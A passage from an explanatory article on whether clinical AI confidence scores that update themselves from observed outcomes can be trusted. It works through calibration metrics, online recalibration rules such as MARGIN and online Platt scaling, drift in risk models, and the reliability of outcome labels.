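# Can AI confidence scores that adjust themselves from observed outcomes be trusted in clinical use?

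## Confidence scores, calibration and learning from outcomes

Some clinical AI systems give each answer a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the chance that the answer is right. Hospitals can use it to decide which answers a doctor should check before anyone acts on them. In many systems, the formula for the score does not change after the developers set it. Some designs add a *calibration agent*, a software component that adjusts later scores, or the thresholds that staff apply to them, based on how earlier cases turned out.

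In an invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and breathlessness. The system processes her chest X-ray and notes and displays "pneumonia, 0.90". Her doctor starts antibiotics. Two days later, an ultrasound scan of the heart establishes that she has heart failure, and a member of staff records the system's answer as wrong. The calibration agent keeps a tally of how many of the underlying model's answers were right. Before this patient, the model had produced 20 answers at 0.90, of which 18 were right, so the screen showed 0.90 unaltered. The tally is now 18 out of 21, so the next time the model produces a 0.90, the screen will show 0.86. Had the scan confirmed pneumonia, the tally would have been 19 out of 21 and the displayed score would have stayed at 0.90 after rounding.

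The loop has five parts, in this order:

1. the score (0.90);
2. the decision that a clinician takes with the score in view (antibiotics);
3. the *outcome label*, which is the recorded verdict on the case ("wrong");
4. the *update rule*, the formula by which a new outcome changes later scores (here, right answers divided by all answers);
5. the new score (0.86), which the next patient's doctor will see.

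A running tally is one of the crudest update rules. The doctor's decision belongs on the list even though that step may involve no software. A doctor who trusts a confidence score of 0.90 may order fewer tests, and treatment can change what the tests find.

### What the numbers mean

Medicine has much longer experience with a related number, the *risk estimate*, which is the predicted probability that a patient will have a given event, such as death within 30 days of an operation. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a confidence score is nearly the same as a risk estimate, since "pneumonia, 0.90" amounts to a 90% probability of pneumonia and "no pneumonia, 0.90" to a 10% probability. The two differ when a system drafts a treatment plan or answers an open question, because there is no event in the patient to count and somebody has to judge whether the answer was right.

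*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that 80 of 100 predictions should be correct if each carries a confidence of 0.8. They also found that image classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. An older, small network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was far too confident. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, and even a perfectly calibrated system gets one in ten of its 0.90 answers wrong, so the mistake about the woman with heart failure proves very little by itself.

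*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones or, for risk estimates, patients who have the event from patients who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a risk score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly selected patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than one who did not (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024, *Perioperative risk scores*). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering.

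A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, and the errors in its risk estimates then affect decisions at whatever threshold people use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of 10-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study in 2 million patients. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

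*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, notes that calibration matters particularly where confidence triggers a search for more evidence, an abstention or a referral to a clinician. The *escalation threshold* is the level of uncertainty above which a case goes to a clinician for review. Suppose a hospital sets it so that clinicians review every answer with a confidence score below 0.80. If answers displayed at 0.85 are right only 65% of the time, many doubtful answers will go unchecked, and nothing on the screen will show the problem.

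### Ten cases worked by hand

Two summary measures appear throughout the literature. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0; lower is better. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across score bins, weighted by bin size. Suppose the pneumonia system answers ten cases, five with a confidence of 0.90 and five with 0.60, and later tests show whether each answer was correct.

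| Score | Verdict | Cases | Squared difference, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | right | 4 | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 1 | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | right | 2 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 3 | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | 1.08 |

The totals add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. The single confident mistake accounts for more than a third of that score.

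For the ECE, put the five 0.90 answers in one bin and the five 0.60 answers in another. In the first bin 80% were right, a gap of 0.10. In the second 40% were right, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the cases, so:

ECE = (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15

The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2. Counting each tie as half a point gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.

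Replacing every 0.90 with 0.80 and every 0.60 with 0.40, the observed frequencies, lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.200. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers doesn't change.

If the system instead gives all ten answers the same score, 0.60, the overall share it got right, the ECE is again zero. But the Brier score is 0.240, worse than with the original miscalibrated scores, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Such a score can't help a doctor decide which answers to check. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) lists a variant of the Brier score that guards against this by scaling it to the value for a null model, which gives every case the average. On that scale, the original ten scores beat the null model by about 6%.

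Real experiments have produced something close to the constant score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a language model to state its chance of success while it carried out simulated household tasks. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the training method, while the success rate was 0.057 per step. ECE and Brier score both improved, but the paper attributes much of that to the model learning the base rate, its overall rate of success. The paper's evidence that the scores also became more informative is a rise in AUROC of between 0.048 and 0.101 on the early steps.

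Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration. One different verdict in a bin of five moves that bin's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out if they fall in the same bin.

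### Calibrators that stay frozen

Replacing a score of 0.90 with 0.80 is a simple example of calibration. Developers normally fit such a correction once, on a held-out set of cases with known answers, and then keep it fixed. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number before they become probabilities. With a temperature of 2 and two possible answers, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 0.90 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling passes the raw output through a logistic curve with a fitted slope and shift. Both methods work and require little computation. In one test, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any of its answers. They assumed, though, that the held-out cases and the later ones came from the same distribution.

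Recent calibrators for AI agents use more inputs but rest on much the same assumption. *MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic agent that examines health records, images and heart tracings, uses software tools to look for more evidence, and classifies each finding as supporting or contradicting its current diagnosis. A logistic formula calculates the confidence score from four quantities: the model's own probability for the diagnosis, the weight of supporting evidence, the coverage of that evidence, and the weight of contradicting evidence. Training sets the weights. The case goes to a human reviewer if the score is low, there is a strong contradiction, or the agent runs out of reasoning rounds.

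Lu and colleagues' worked example resembles the invented one. The agent starts from pneumonia, gathers blood results and image findings, and ends at heart failure, whose probability rises from 0.39 to 0.89. They call this a closed loop, but unlike the loop above, it runs within a single case. Nobody feeds the patient's eventual outcome back into the formula, so the weights stay the same from patient to patient. The calibration step lowered the agent's ECE from 0.101 to 0.065 but hardly changed its AUROC (0.882 without the step, 0.884 with it), the same pattern as in the ten cases. All of these results come from retrospective benchmarks. Lu and colleagues leave prospective testing, and adaptation to shifting data and guidelines, to future work.

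The second example is not medical. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a logistic formula with 48 inputs. The inputs summarise the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words at each step of a task, covering the start, the end and the changes in between. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.454, which the fitted formula reduced to 0.102.

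### Why a frozen correction goes stale

Zhang and colleagues also applied calibrators fitted on one set of questions to another set without refitting them. On GPQA, a calibrator fitted on short factual questions had an ECE of 0.304, three times that of a calibrator fitted on GPQA itself. The gap was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where a calibrator fitted on a multiple-choice exam had an ECE of 0.504, against 0.031 for one fitted on Humanity's Last Exam. These last two calibrators had almost the same AUROC (0.645 and 0.644), so someone monitoring only discrimination would not have noticed that the transferred calibrator's probabilities were far less accurate. Between similar kinds of question, a transferred calibrator sometimes did better than one fitted on the target set.

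These were changes of task, but a change of model can have the same effect, because the six language models in the study differed in how miscalibrated they were before correction. GPT-4o had the best raw discrimination of the six but was noticeably worse calibrated than GPT-4.1. This suggests that if a vendor replaced one model with another, the hospital would be left with a correction fitted to the old model.

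The evidence on changes in patients and tests is clinical and older, and comes from risk models. EuroSCORE, a European score for the risk of death after heart surgery, is the standard example of *drift*, a change over time in the relation between scores and outcomes. Bedford and colleagues describe how surgical results improved quickly while the formula did not change, until predicted mortality was more than double observed mortality. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that EuroSCORE's replacement appeared about 13 years after the original. It also cites nine real-world examples in which measuring the same predictor differently was enough to spoil calibration.

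Moving a model to another hospital has similar effects, and the direction of the error can be hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries whose developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there, at 44%.

Learning from outcomes helps because they show whether the scores are too high or too low. There is also a statistical argument for adjusting only the scores and leaving the model alone. According to a systematic review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, simple recalibration often does about as well as re-estimating the whole model when discrimination is good but calibration is poor. It is less clear how often to recalibrate. Jenkins and colleagues describe a range from never updating a model,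 through occasional revision (EuroSCORE) and yearly revision (the QRISK models), to updating continuously as data arrive, which is closer to what a calibration agent does. They favour moving towards continuous updating, but warn that a patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different risk from one day to the next, and that nobody is sure how much weight old data should keep.

A few updates may do much to keep a model calibrated. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a study by Davis and colleagues of a model for kidney injury after a heart catheter procedure. Over six years, monitoring led them to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice, which left it better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk. Such updating seems rare in hospitals. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation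 and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 risk models in clinical use and found that only 13% had been updated since their introduction. Developers had assessed calibration for only 32%.

The clinical literature on updating mostly concerns risk estimates, where the outcome is a defined event such as a death or a readmission. Work on language-model agents concerns confidence in answers, and much of it uses code, mathematics or quiz questions, which can be checked with a test program or an answer key. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026), for instance, updates scores from later outcomes on tasks of this kind. Most of the evidence that software can use outcomes to correct its confidence in an answer therefore comes from outside medicine, although most of the evidence that probabilities become outdated is medical. An exception is *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*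 (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which uses clinicians' verdicts to recalculate a language model's confidence about cancer treatment histories, so far in simulations on the records of 136 patients.

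## How outcomes are turned into new scores

The tally in the invented hospital gives a case from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so each new case changes the score less as cases accumulate. After 20 cases, one wrong answer moved the displayed score from 0.90 to 0.86. After 2,000, it would move the score by less than 0.001. Many update rules therefore give recent outcomes more weight, but deciding how much more is hard. In MARGIN, which Armstrong tested on programming, mathematics and quiz questions, a single number controls how much more weight recent outcomes get, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

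### MARGIN step by step

MARGIN corrects the confidence that language models state in their own answers. It keeps a separate record for each model and divides the scale from 0 to 1 into three equal bands, so all of a model's answers above about 0.67 share one record. The record holds two running averages, one of how often the answers were right and one of the confidence that the model stated. When an outcome arrives, both averages move a small step towards the new case:

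new accuracy = 0.96 × old accuracy + 0.04 × outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

new mean confidence = 0.96 × old mean confidence + 0.04 × stated confidence

The learning rate is 0.04. A band's correction factor is its accuracy divided by its mean confidence. In Armstrong's example, a model was right 60% of the time in a band where its stated confidence averaged 0.90. The factor is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, so the model's next score of 0.90 becomes 0.60. Every score in the band is multiplied by the same factor, so a 0.75 would become 0.50, whether or not the answers scored 0.75 were the unreliable ones.

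Both averages start at the middle of the band, so the factor is initially 1. Suppose the pneumonia model ran under MARGIN and the woman with heart failure was its first patient. Its wrong answer, given with a confidence of 0.90, lowers the average accuracy from 0.833 to 0.80 and raises the average confidence from 0.833 to 0.836. The next time the model gives a confidence of 0.90, the screen shows 0.86. If the first answer had been right, the screen would have shown just above 0.90.

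A band with few cases produces an erratic factor, so MARGIN blends each band's factor with one calculated from all of that model's bands, a step called shrinkage. The band's own factor gets a weight of n/(n + 100), where n is the number of cases in the band. If the band's factor is 0.67 and the overall factor is 0.90, the blend is 0.85 after 25 cases and 0.69 after 900. Because n keeps growing while the averages discount old cases, the band's own factor eventually gets nearly all the weight, even though it still reflects only the last few dozen outcomes. Removing shrinkage made no clear difference in four of Armstrong's six tests and lowered the calibration error in the other two.

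Finally, MARGIN clips any result outside the range from 0 to 1. If a model has been right 90% of the time in a band where its average stated confidence is 0.75, the factor is 1.2. A stated 0.95 in that band then becomes 1.14, which MARGIN cuts to 1. A clinician would see a score that implies certainty, even though one in ten answers in that band is wrong.

The bands can also change the order of the answers. With a factor of 0.67 in the top band and 1 in the middle band, an answer at 0.65 keeps its score while one at 0.70 drops to 0.47. Temperature scaling can't reorder answers. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* argues that a correction which reorders the scores has fundamentally changed the risk model and shouldn't strictly count as recalibration. Reordering helped in Armstrong's tests, though. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same BigCodeBench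 programming problem, the right answer had the higher raw confidence 42% of the time and the higher corrected confidence 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The paired answers came from different models, each with its own corrections, so a hospital running only one model shouldn't expect the same gain.

### Speed against noise

At a learning rate of 0.04, each case counts 4% less than the one after it. Armstrong puts the effective memory at roughly 1/0.04, or 25 cases, although older cases still carry 36% of the weight. An average over so few cases is noisy. If the true accuracy is a steady 0.60, the standard deviation of the estimate is

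√(0.04/1.96 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.07

so the estimate will be below 0.53 or above 0.67 about a third of the time, although nothing about the model or the cases has changed.

A lower rate reduces the noise but delays the response to a real change. In the table below, the memory, noise and response columns are calculated, and the last two columns are Armstrong's measurements of ECE on a scale of 0 to 100. The large change was a move from the HumanEval programming problems to the much harder BigCodeBench. The mild change kept the same MBPP problems and answers but applied stricter tests.

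| Learning rate | Memory (cases) | Standard deviation at true accuracy 0.60 | Average estimate 25 cases after accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.60 | ECE, large change | ECE, mild change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 47.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.32 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 16.3 | 13.3 |

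Doubling the rate from 0.04 to 0.08 helped after the large change and hurt after the mild one, so the best rate depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance. The rate of 0.005 probably did very poorly because each model had only about 130 usable BigCodeBench answers, fewer than the 200 cases in the rule's memory. A hospital would also need time to collect enough cases. If staff verify two answers a week in a given band, 25 cases take about three months and 200 take nearly two years.

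### Unequal rates for right and wrong answers

A designer who worries about overconfidence might want the score to fall quickly after a mistake and recover slowly. Armstrong proves that this biases the estimate permanently. Let θ be the true accuracy, m the current estimate, u the learning rate after a right answer and d the rate after a wrong one. A right answer raises the estimate by u(1 − m) and a wrong one lowers it by dm. On average, the estimate settles where the rises and falls balance:

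θ × u × (1 − m) = (1 − θ) × d × m

which rearranges to

m = uθ / (uθ + d(1 − θ))

With update rates of 0.04 after successes and 0.08 after failures, a true accuracy θ of 0.90 makes the estimate m settle at 0.036/(0.036 + 0.008), or about 0.82. Collecting more cases won't correct this, because m settles at θ only if the two rates are equal. The proof assumes independent outcomes and a constant accuracy, and it covers only the accuracy average, so it doesn't show which rates work best when conditions change.

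If a hospital with these unequal rates reviews every answer scored below 0.80, it will review answers whose true accuracy is as high as about 0.89. That much caution may be sensible, but the hospital could achieve it more openly by keeping the score an accurate probability and raising the review threshold.

Unequal rates raised ECE far more after the mild change than after the large one. After the mild change, using 0.02 for successes and 0.08 for failures raised ECE from 2.9 to 27.4. After the large change, the same rates raised it by 3.7 points (95% interval −4.1 to 9.5). A fast fall in scores was more appropriate there because the models were getting most of the new problems wrong.

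### What happened when the tasks changed

Armstrong's main experiment simulates a sudden change in workload. Nine cloud-hosted language models answered one set of problems and then a different set. MARGIN updated its averages throughout, using a verdict on each usable answer from a test program or answer key, and it kept those averages when the problems changed. It scored each new answer before receiving the outcome. Armstrong ran the whole sequence in 100 random orders and calculated 95% intervals by resampling the problems.

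When the task changed from 164 HumanEval problems to 144 BigCodeBench problems, MARGIN reduced the ECE of the models' confidence scores from 66.79 to 12.99, a drop of 53.80 points (interval 50.16 to 54.41). When the task changed from science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to business questions in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, MARGIN reduced ECE from 18.70 to 2.85, a drop of 15.85 points (12.50 to 17.00). None of these tasks involves patient care.

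The reductions are large partly because raw confidence was so poor. An ECE of 13 would still be troubling in a hospital, where it could mean that answers displayed at 0.80 are right 67% of the time. Armstrong also ran a harder test by giving the same outcomes to five other update rules. Online Platt scaling did best of the five on the programming change, with an ECE of 15.32, which was 2.33 points (1.93 to 2.63) higher than MARGIN's. On the exam questions its ECE was 3.17, and the difference from MARGIN was inconclusive. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a reasonably quick update rule at all. Three rules that used the last 200 cases did much worse on the programming change, with ECEs between 41 and 44. This fits the pattern in the table, although the comparison doesn't isolate memory length as the cause.

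There are reasons to expect MARGIN to do worse in clinical use than in these tests. Armstrong averaged the results of the 100 orders before calculating ECE, which lets some errors from different runs cancel, but a hospital gets only one run. The changes of task were abrupt, whereas the drift that made EuroSCORE inaccurate took years. MARGIN also did worse than four of the five rival rules on BigCodeBench when it started with no history, and its error rose steeply when outcomes came back for only one model's answer to each problem. The code and data aren't public, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

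### Online Platt scaling

The rival that came closest to MARGIN has a better-developed theory. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, take the frozen Platt correction and re-estimate it as outcomes arrive. The correction works on the log-odds of a score p, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of new score = a × log-odds of old score + b

The slope, a, makes scores more or less extreme. Setting it to 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2. The shift, b, moves all scores in the same direction. A value of −0.69 halves the odds, which turns 0.90 into 0.82 and 0.20 into 0.11. The correction to a score of 0.75 depends on how the model did at every level of confidence, because the method doesn't group scores into bands.

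In one simulation, Gupta and Ramdas let the inputs drift over 6,000 cases until the original model's predictions were the opposite of the truth. The online rule flipped the predictions, which requires a negative slope, and became accurate again. This was the right response in the simulation, but in a hospital it would mean that software had reversed the ranking of patients, perhaps because of some faulty outcome labels. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* treats only positive slopes as valid recalibration. Restricting the slope, a, to positive values would prevent such a reversal.

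Log loss is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what happened. For any sequence of outcomes, the method's total log loss is guaranteed not to exceed that of the best fixed a and b, chosen with hindsight, by more than an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. Even for the narrowest range of corrections that the theorem covers, the permitted excess after 100 cases is about 118, or 1.18 per case, whereas giving 0.50 to everything gives a total penalty of only 0.69 per case. The guarantee becomes informative after thousands of cases (after 10,000, the permitted excess is about 0.02 per case), although the rule may do well in practice long before that.

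Matching the best fixed correction also doesn't ensure good calibration, because the best straight line in log-odds may fit badly. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a step called calibeating, which sorts the corrected scores into ten bins and replaces each score with the share of past cases in its bin that turned out positive. If 85% of past cases scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, the next case in that bin gets 0.85. This is the same tally the invented hospital used, applied after a Platt correction. Guaranteeing calibration for every possible sequence also requires choosing randomly between bins, and a doctor might struggle to explain to a patient why the score depends partly on chance.

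### Adjusting coverage instead of a probability

A calibration agent can also leave the probabilities alone and change how many possible answers the system lists. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a rule of this kind. Imagine a system that lists possible diagnoses and aims to include the correct one for 90% of patients. An internal setting, which starts at 0.10, controls the length of the list. After each patient:

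new setting = old setting + 0.005 × (0.10 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the correct diagnosis was not on the list and 0 if it was. A miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes later lists longer. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The step size of 0.005 is the one that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, which included predicting stock-market volatility. A larger step adapts faster but makes the length of the lists swing more, the same trade as with MARGIN's learning rate.

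The long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal methods, since it holds only on average over the stream of cases. A month with many misses can therefore be offset by months with few. With the settings above, the proof allows the share of misses to be off by up to 181 divided by the number of patients, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and about 2 points after 10,000. If the setting falls below zero, the list includes every possible diagnosis, which helps meet the target because it can't miss but gives the doctor no information. The rule also never produces a probability that a particular diagnosis, such as pneumonia, is right for this patient, so it can't replace a calibrated confidence score.

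### The rules used for clinical risk models

Medical statisticians use the same two-number formula as Platt scaling but call it *logistic recalibration*, with b as the intercept and a as the slope. The method goes back to a proposal by Cox in 1958. Fitting the two numbers to new patients also shows what has gone wrong with the model's predictions. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that an intercept below 0 means the model overpredicts risk, and a slope below 1 means its coefficients are too large for these patients.

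The simplest rule re-estimates only the intercept, and the next re-estimates the slope as well. A full refit re-estimates the weight of every predictor, such as age or kidney function, and so replaces the model itself. According to *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018), updating from one case or a handful can make a model unstable, so these rules normally use a batch of data covering a month or a year. MARGIN, by contrast, updates after every case.

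Bayesian updating treats the previous estimates as evidence of a certain strength and combines them with the new cases. A *forgetting factor* slightly below 1 weakens the old evidence at each step. In the invented hospital, the old evidence was 18 right answers out of 20. A forgetting factor of 0.9 would shrink it to 16.2 out of 18 before the wrong answer was added, giving a score of 16.2/19, or 0.853, compared with 0.857 without forgetting. A factor of 0.5 would give 9/11, or 0.82. MARGIN's 0.96 has much the same effect. Because they were concerned about over-updating, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) developed Bayesian rules with performance guarantees in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*.

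The most direct comparison uses records of real patients, though no doctor saw the updated scores. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, built a model of death within a year of a lung transplant from 2,853 American patients. They then updated it in several ways over 24 quarters, covering another 10,948 patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. Mortality was falling over the period. These are the results when each update used only the latest quarter:

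| Rule | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Sixty deaths were far too few to re-estimate 15 numbers. The slope of 0.02 means that almost all of the difference the refitted models predicted between high-risk and low-risk patients was spurious. Refitting on two years of data each time improved the Brier score to 0.113 and the AUROC to 0.602, which only matched simple recalibration.

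The recalibrated model was barely better than giving every patient the overall death rate of 13.2%, which would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115. Recalibration had corrected the average level of risk, but the predictors were still weak. The analysis also updated the model with each quarter's one-year outcomes before testing it on the next quarter, but a real hospital would have had to wait most of a year to learn those outcomes.

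In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many outcomes each rule needs. They froze a score built from a 2015 survey of American school students and tried to correct it in four later surveys. The data are students' answers about suicide attempts in the past year, so the evidence is about populations, not patient care. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. With 250 new outcomes, of which perhaps 25 would be reported attempts, a full refit lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04, and recalibrating only the intercept did better than the refit in all 50 repetitions. Even intercept recalibration needed many outcomes, meeting the study's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 outcomes and in 92%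 to 100% with 2,000. By comparison, MARGIN's memory of 25 cases looks very small.

Whether to adjust only the intercept or the slope as well seems to depend on the model. For a malnutrition model already in use at a group of New York hospitals, adjusting both worked better than adjusting the intercept alone (*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*). In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a model for hospital patients with COVID-19 was updated only when its calibration error passed a limit, and adjusting the intercept alone worked almost as well as adjusting both.

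Refitting sometimes gives better results. In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, it raised the C-index, a relative of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, from 0.69 to 0.81 when the analysts left missing values unfilled, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 under one method of filling them in. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a statistical test favored refitting over recalibration, but recalibration achieved nearly all of the improvement. Recalibrating the intercept and slope lowered the original model's Brier score on later patients from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting lowered it to 0.157.

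A calibration agent that adjusts only the scores can't refit the underlying model. Based on the clinical evidence, this makes little difference while new outcomes are scarce, but it matters once the model no longer ranks patients well.

### When updating makes a sound model worse

An update rule adjusts the scores after both real changes and runs of bad luck, because it cannot distinguish between them. If the scores were correct to begin with, every adjustment is an error, and the updating itself causes drift.

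In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated 600 sets of patients. They built a survival model on 10,000 people in each set and updated it every quarter by recalibrating the intercept, refitting or Bayesian updating. When the event rate stayed at 5% a year, all the updated models were less well calibrated than the unchanged original, and they distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients about as well as it did. When the rate drifted down to 2% or up to 8%, all the updated models had better average calibration than the original.

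With a learning rate of 0.04 and a true accuracy of 0.60, MARGIN's updates add a typical error of 7 percentage points. As a rough guide, then, a frozen score that is off by 3 points is better left alone, while one that is off by 20 is worth correcting. The language models in Armstrong's programming test were off by 67 points on average, so the error added by updating hardly mattered. A clinical model recalibrated last year may be much more accurate than that to begin with.

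Noise of this size also interferes with escalation to clinicians. If a hospital reviews every answer scored below 0.80, and the answers are right 75% of the time, the score's typical error is about 0.06. Chance alone would then lift the displayed score above the threshold roughly one time in five. Because successive estimates share most of their cases, the score would tend to stay there for several patients in a row, and no clinician would check the answers for those patients.

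Updating scores after a real change can also make them worse if the change doesn't last. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) examines three models that predict clicks on adverts, where outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. In one of the two test periods, all three models predicted too few clicks at first and too many three days later, although the researchers had expected calibration to worsen steadily with time since training. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model's predictions were far off, but it sometimes did harm.

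Tanner and colleagues, also working retrospectively, used the records of a million British adults to model deaths from COVID-19 and updated the model every three months. They recalibrated the intercept on data from August to October 2020 and tested the model on the following winter. Its calibration intercept was 3.16, where 0 is the target and a positive value means the model predicted too few deaths. The original model from the spring, with no updating, had an intercept of 0.56. Refitting and Bayesian updating gave intercepts very close to 0 that winter, probably because those models could include regional infection rates as a new predictor, which an intercept correction can't do. In the next quarter, the original model had the best calibration intercept of the four.

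## Which outcomes reach the system, and when

Most of the tests described so far gave the update rules correct, prompt labels. In hospitals, some labels are wrong, some arrive months after the system's answer, and many never arrive. An update rule applies the same arithmetic to good and bad labels, so bad labels can make an accurate score less accurate.

### What can serve as a label

The woman with heart failure had a clear label because an ultrasound scan settled the question within two days. Many cases don't have a clear label. The table lists six common sources of labels, with typical arrival times.

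| Label | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Days | The needle can miss the diseased tissue, and pathologists disagree |
| Later imaging | Hours to months | The disease may have appeared or cleared since the system's answer |
| Readmission | Up to the end of a set period, such as 30 or 180 days | Patients may go to another hospital or come back for an unrelated reason |
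| Death | Up to the end of a set period | A death doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right |
| Billing code | Weeks | Staff choose codes for payment, and a code may reflect a suspicion that later tests ruled out |
| Clinician agreement | Minutes | The clinician may be wrong, or may accept the answer without checking it |

Diagnoses can differ even when they are based on biopsies. In *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a cervical screening study in India, two institutions' diagnoses of precancerous changes agreed in 94.9% of cases overall but in only 60.9% of positive ones. Deaths are easier to define, but a hospital may not learn of them. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) point out in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* that if a patient has no further visits, the record may not show whether they were alive a year later unless the hospital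 links it to a register of deaths.

Some labels record what staff did, which is only indirect evidence of what was wrong with the patient. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) used a stent or bypass operation within 10 days as a sign of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. That label depends on a doctor's decision to operate. For patients who had no invasive test, the paper used major cardiovascular events within 30 days, while acknowledging that some missed cases lead to no such event and that some events have other causes. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a heart-disease system, HetMedAgent, partly on the severity of future admissions. The paper counted any stay of six days or more as severe, which would include a patient who spent the sixth day waiting for a place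 in a care home.

Random mistakes in the labels do more than add noise. Suppose that staff record 95% of right answers as right but notice only 70% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is 0.80, the observed accuracy is

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82

which looks harmless. But if the true accuracy drops to 0.50, the observed accuracy drops only to 0.63. The calibration agent would correct for less than two-thirds of the fall, however many cases it processed.

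Labels can also be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. It recommends that people who document datasets flag labels at high risk of bias, including those that depend on one person's discretion. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, nobody can tell from observational data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, although reviewing a subset of records more closely can uncover some errors. A calibration agent usually has only the labels, so people have to do this review.

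### Waiting for the outcome

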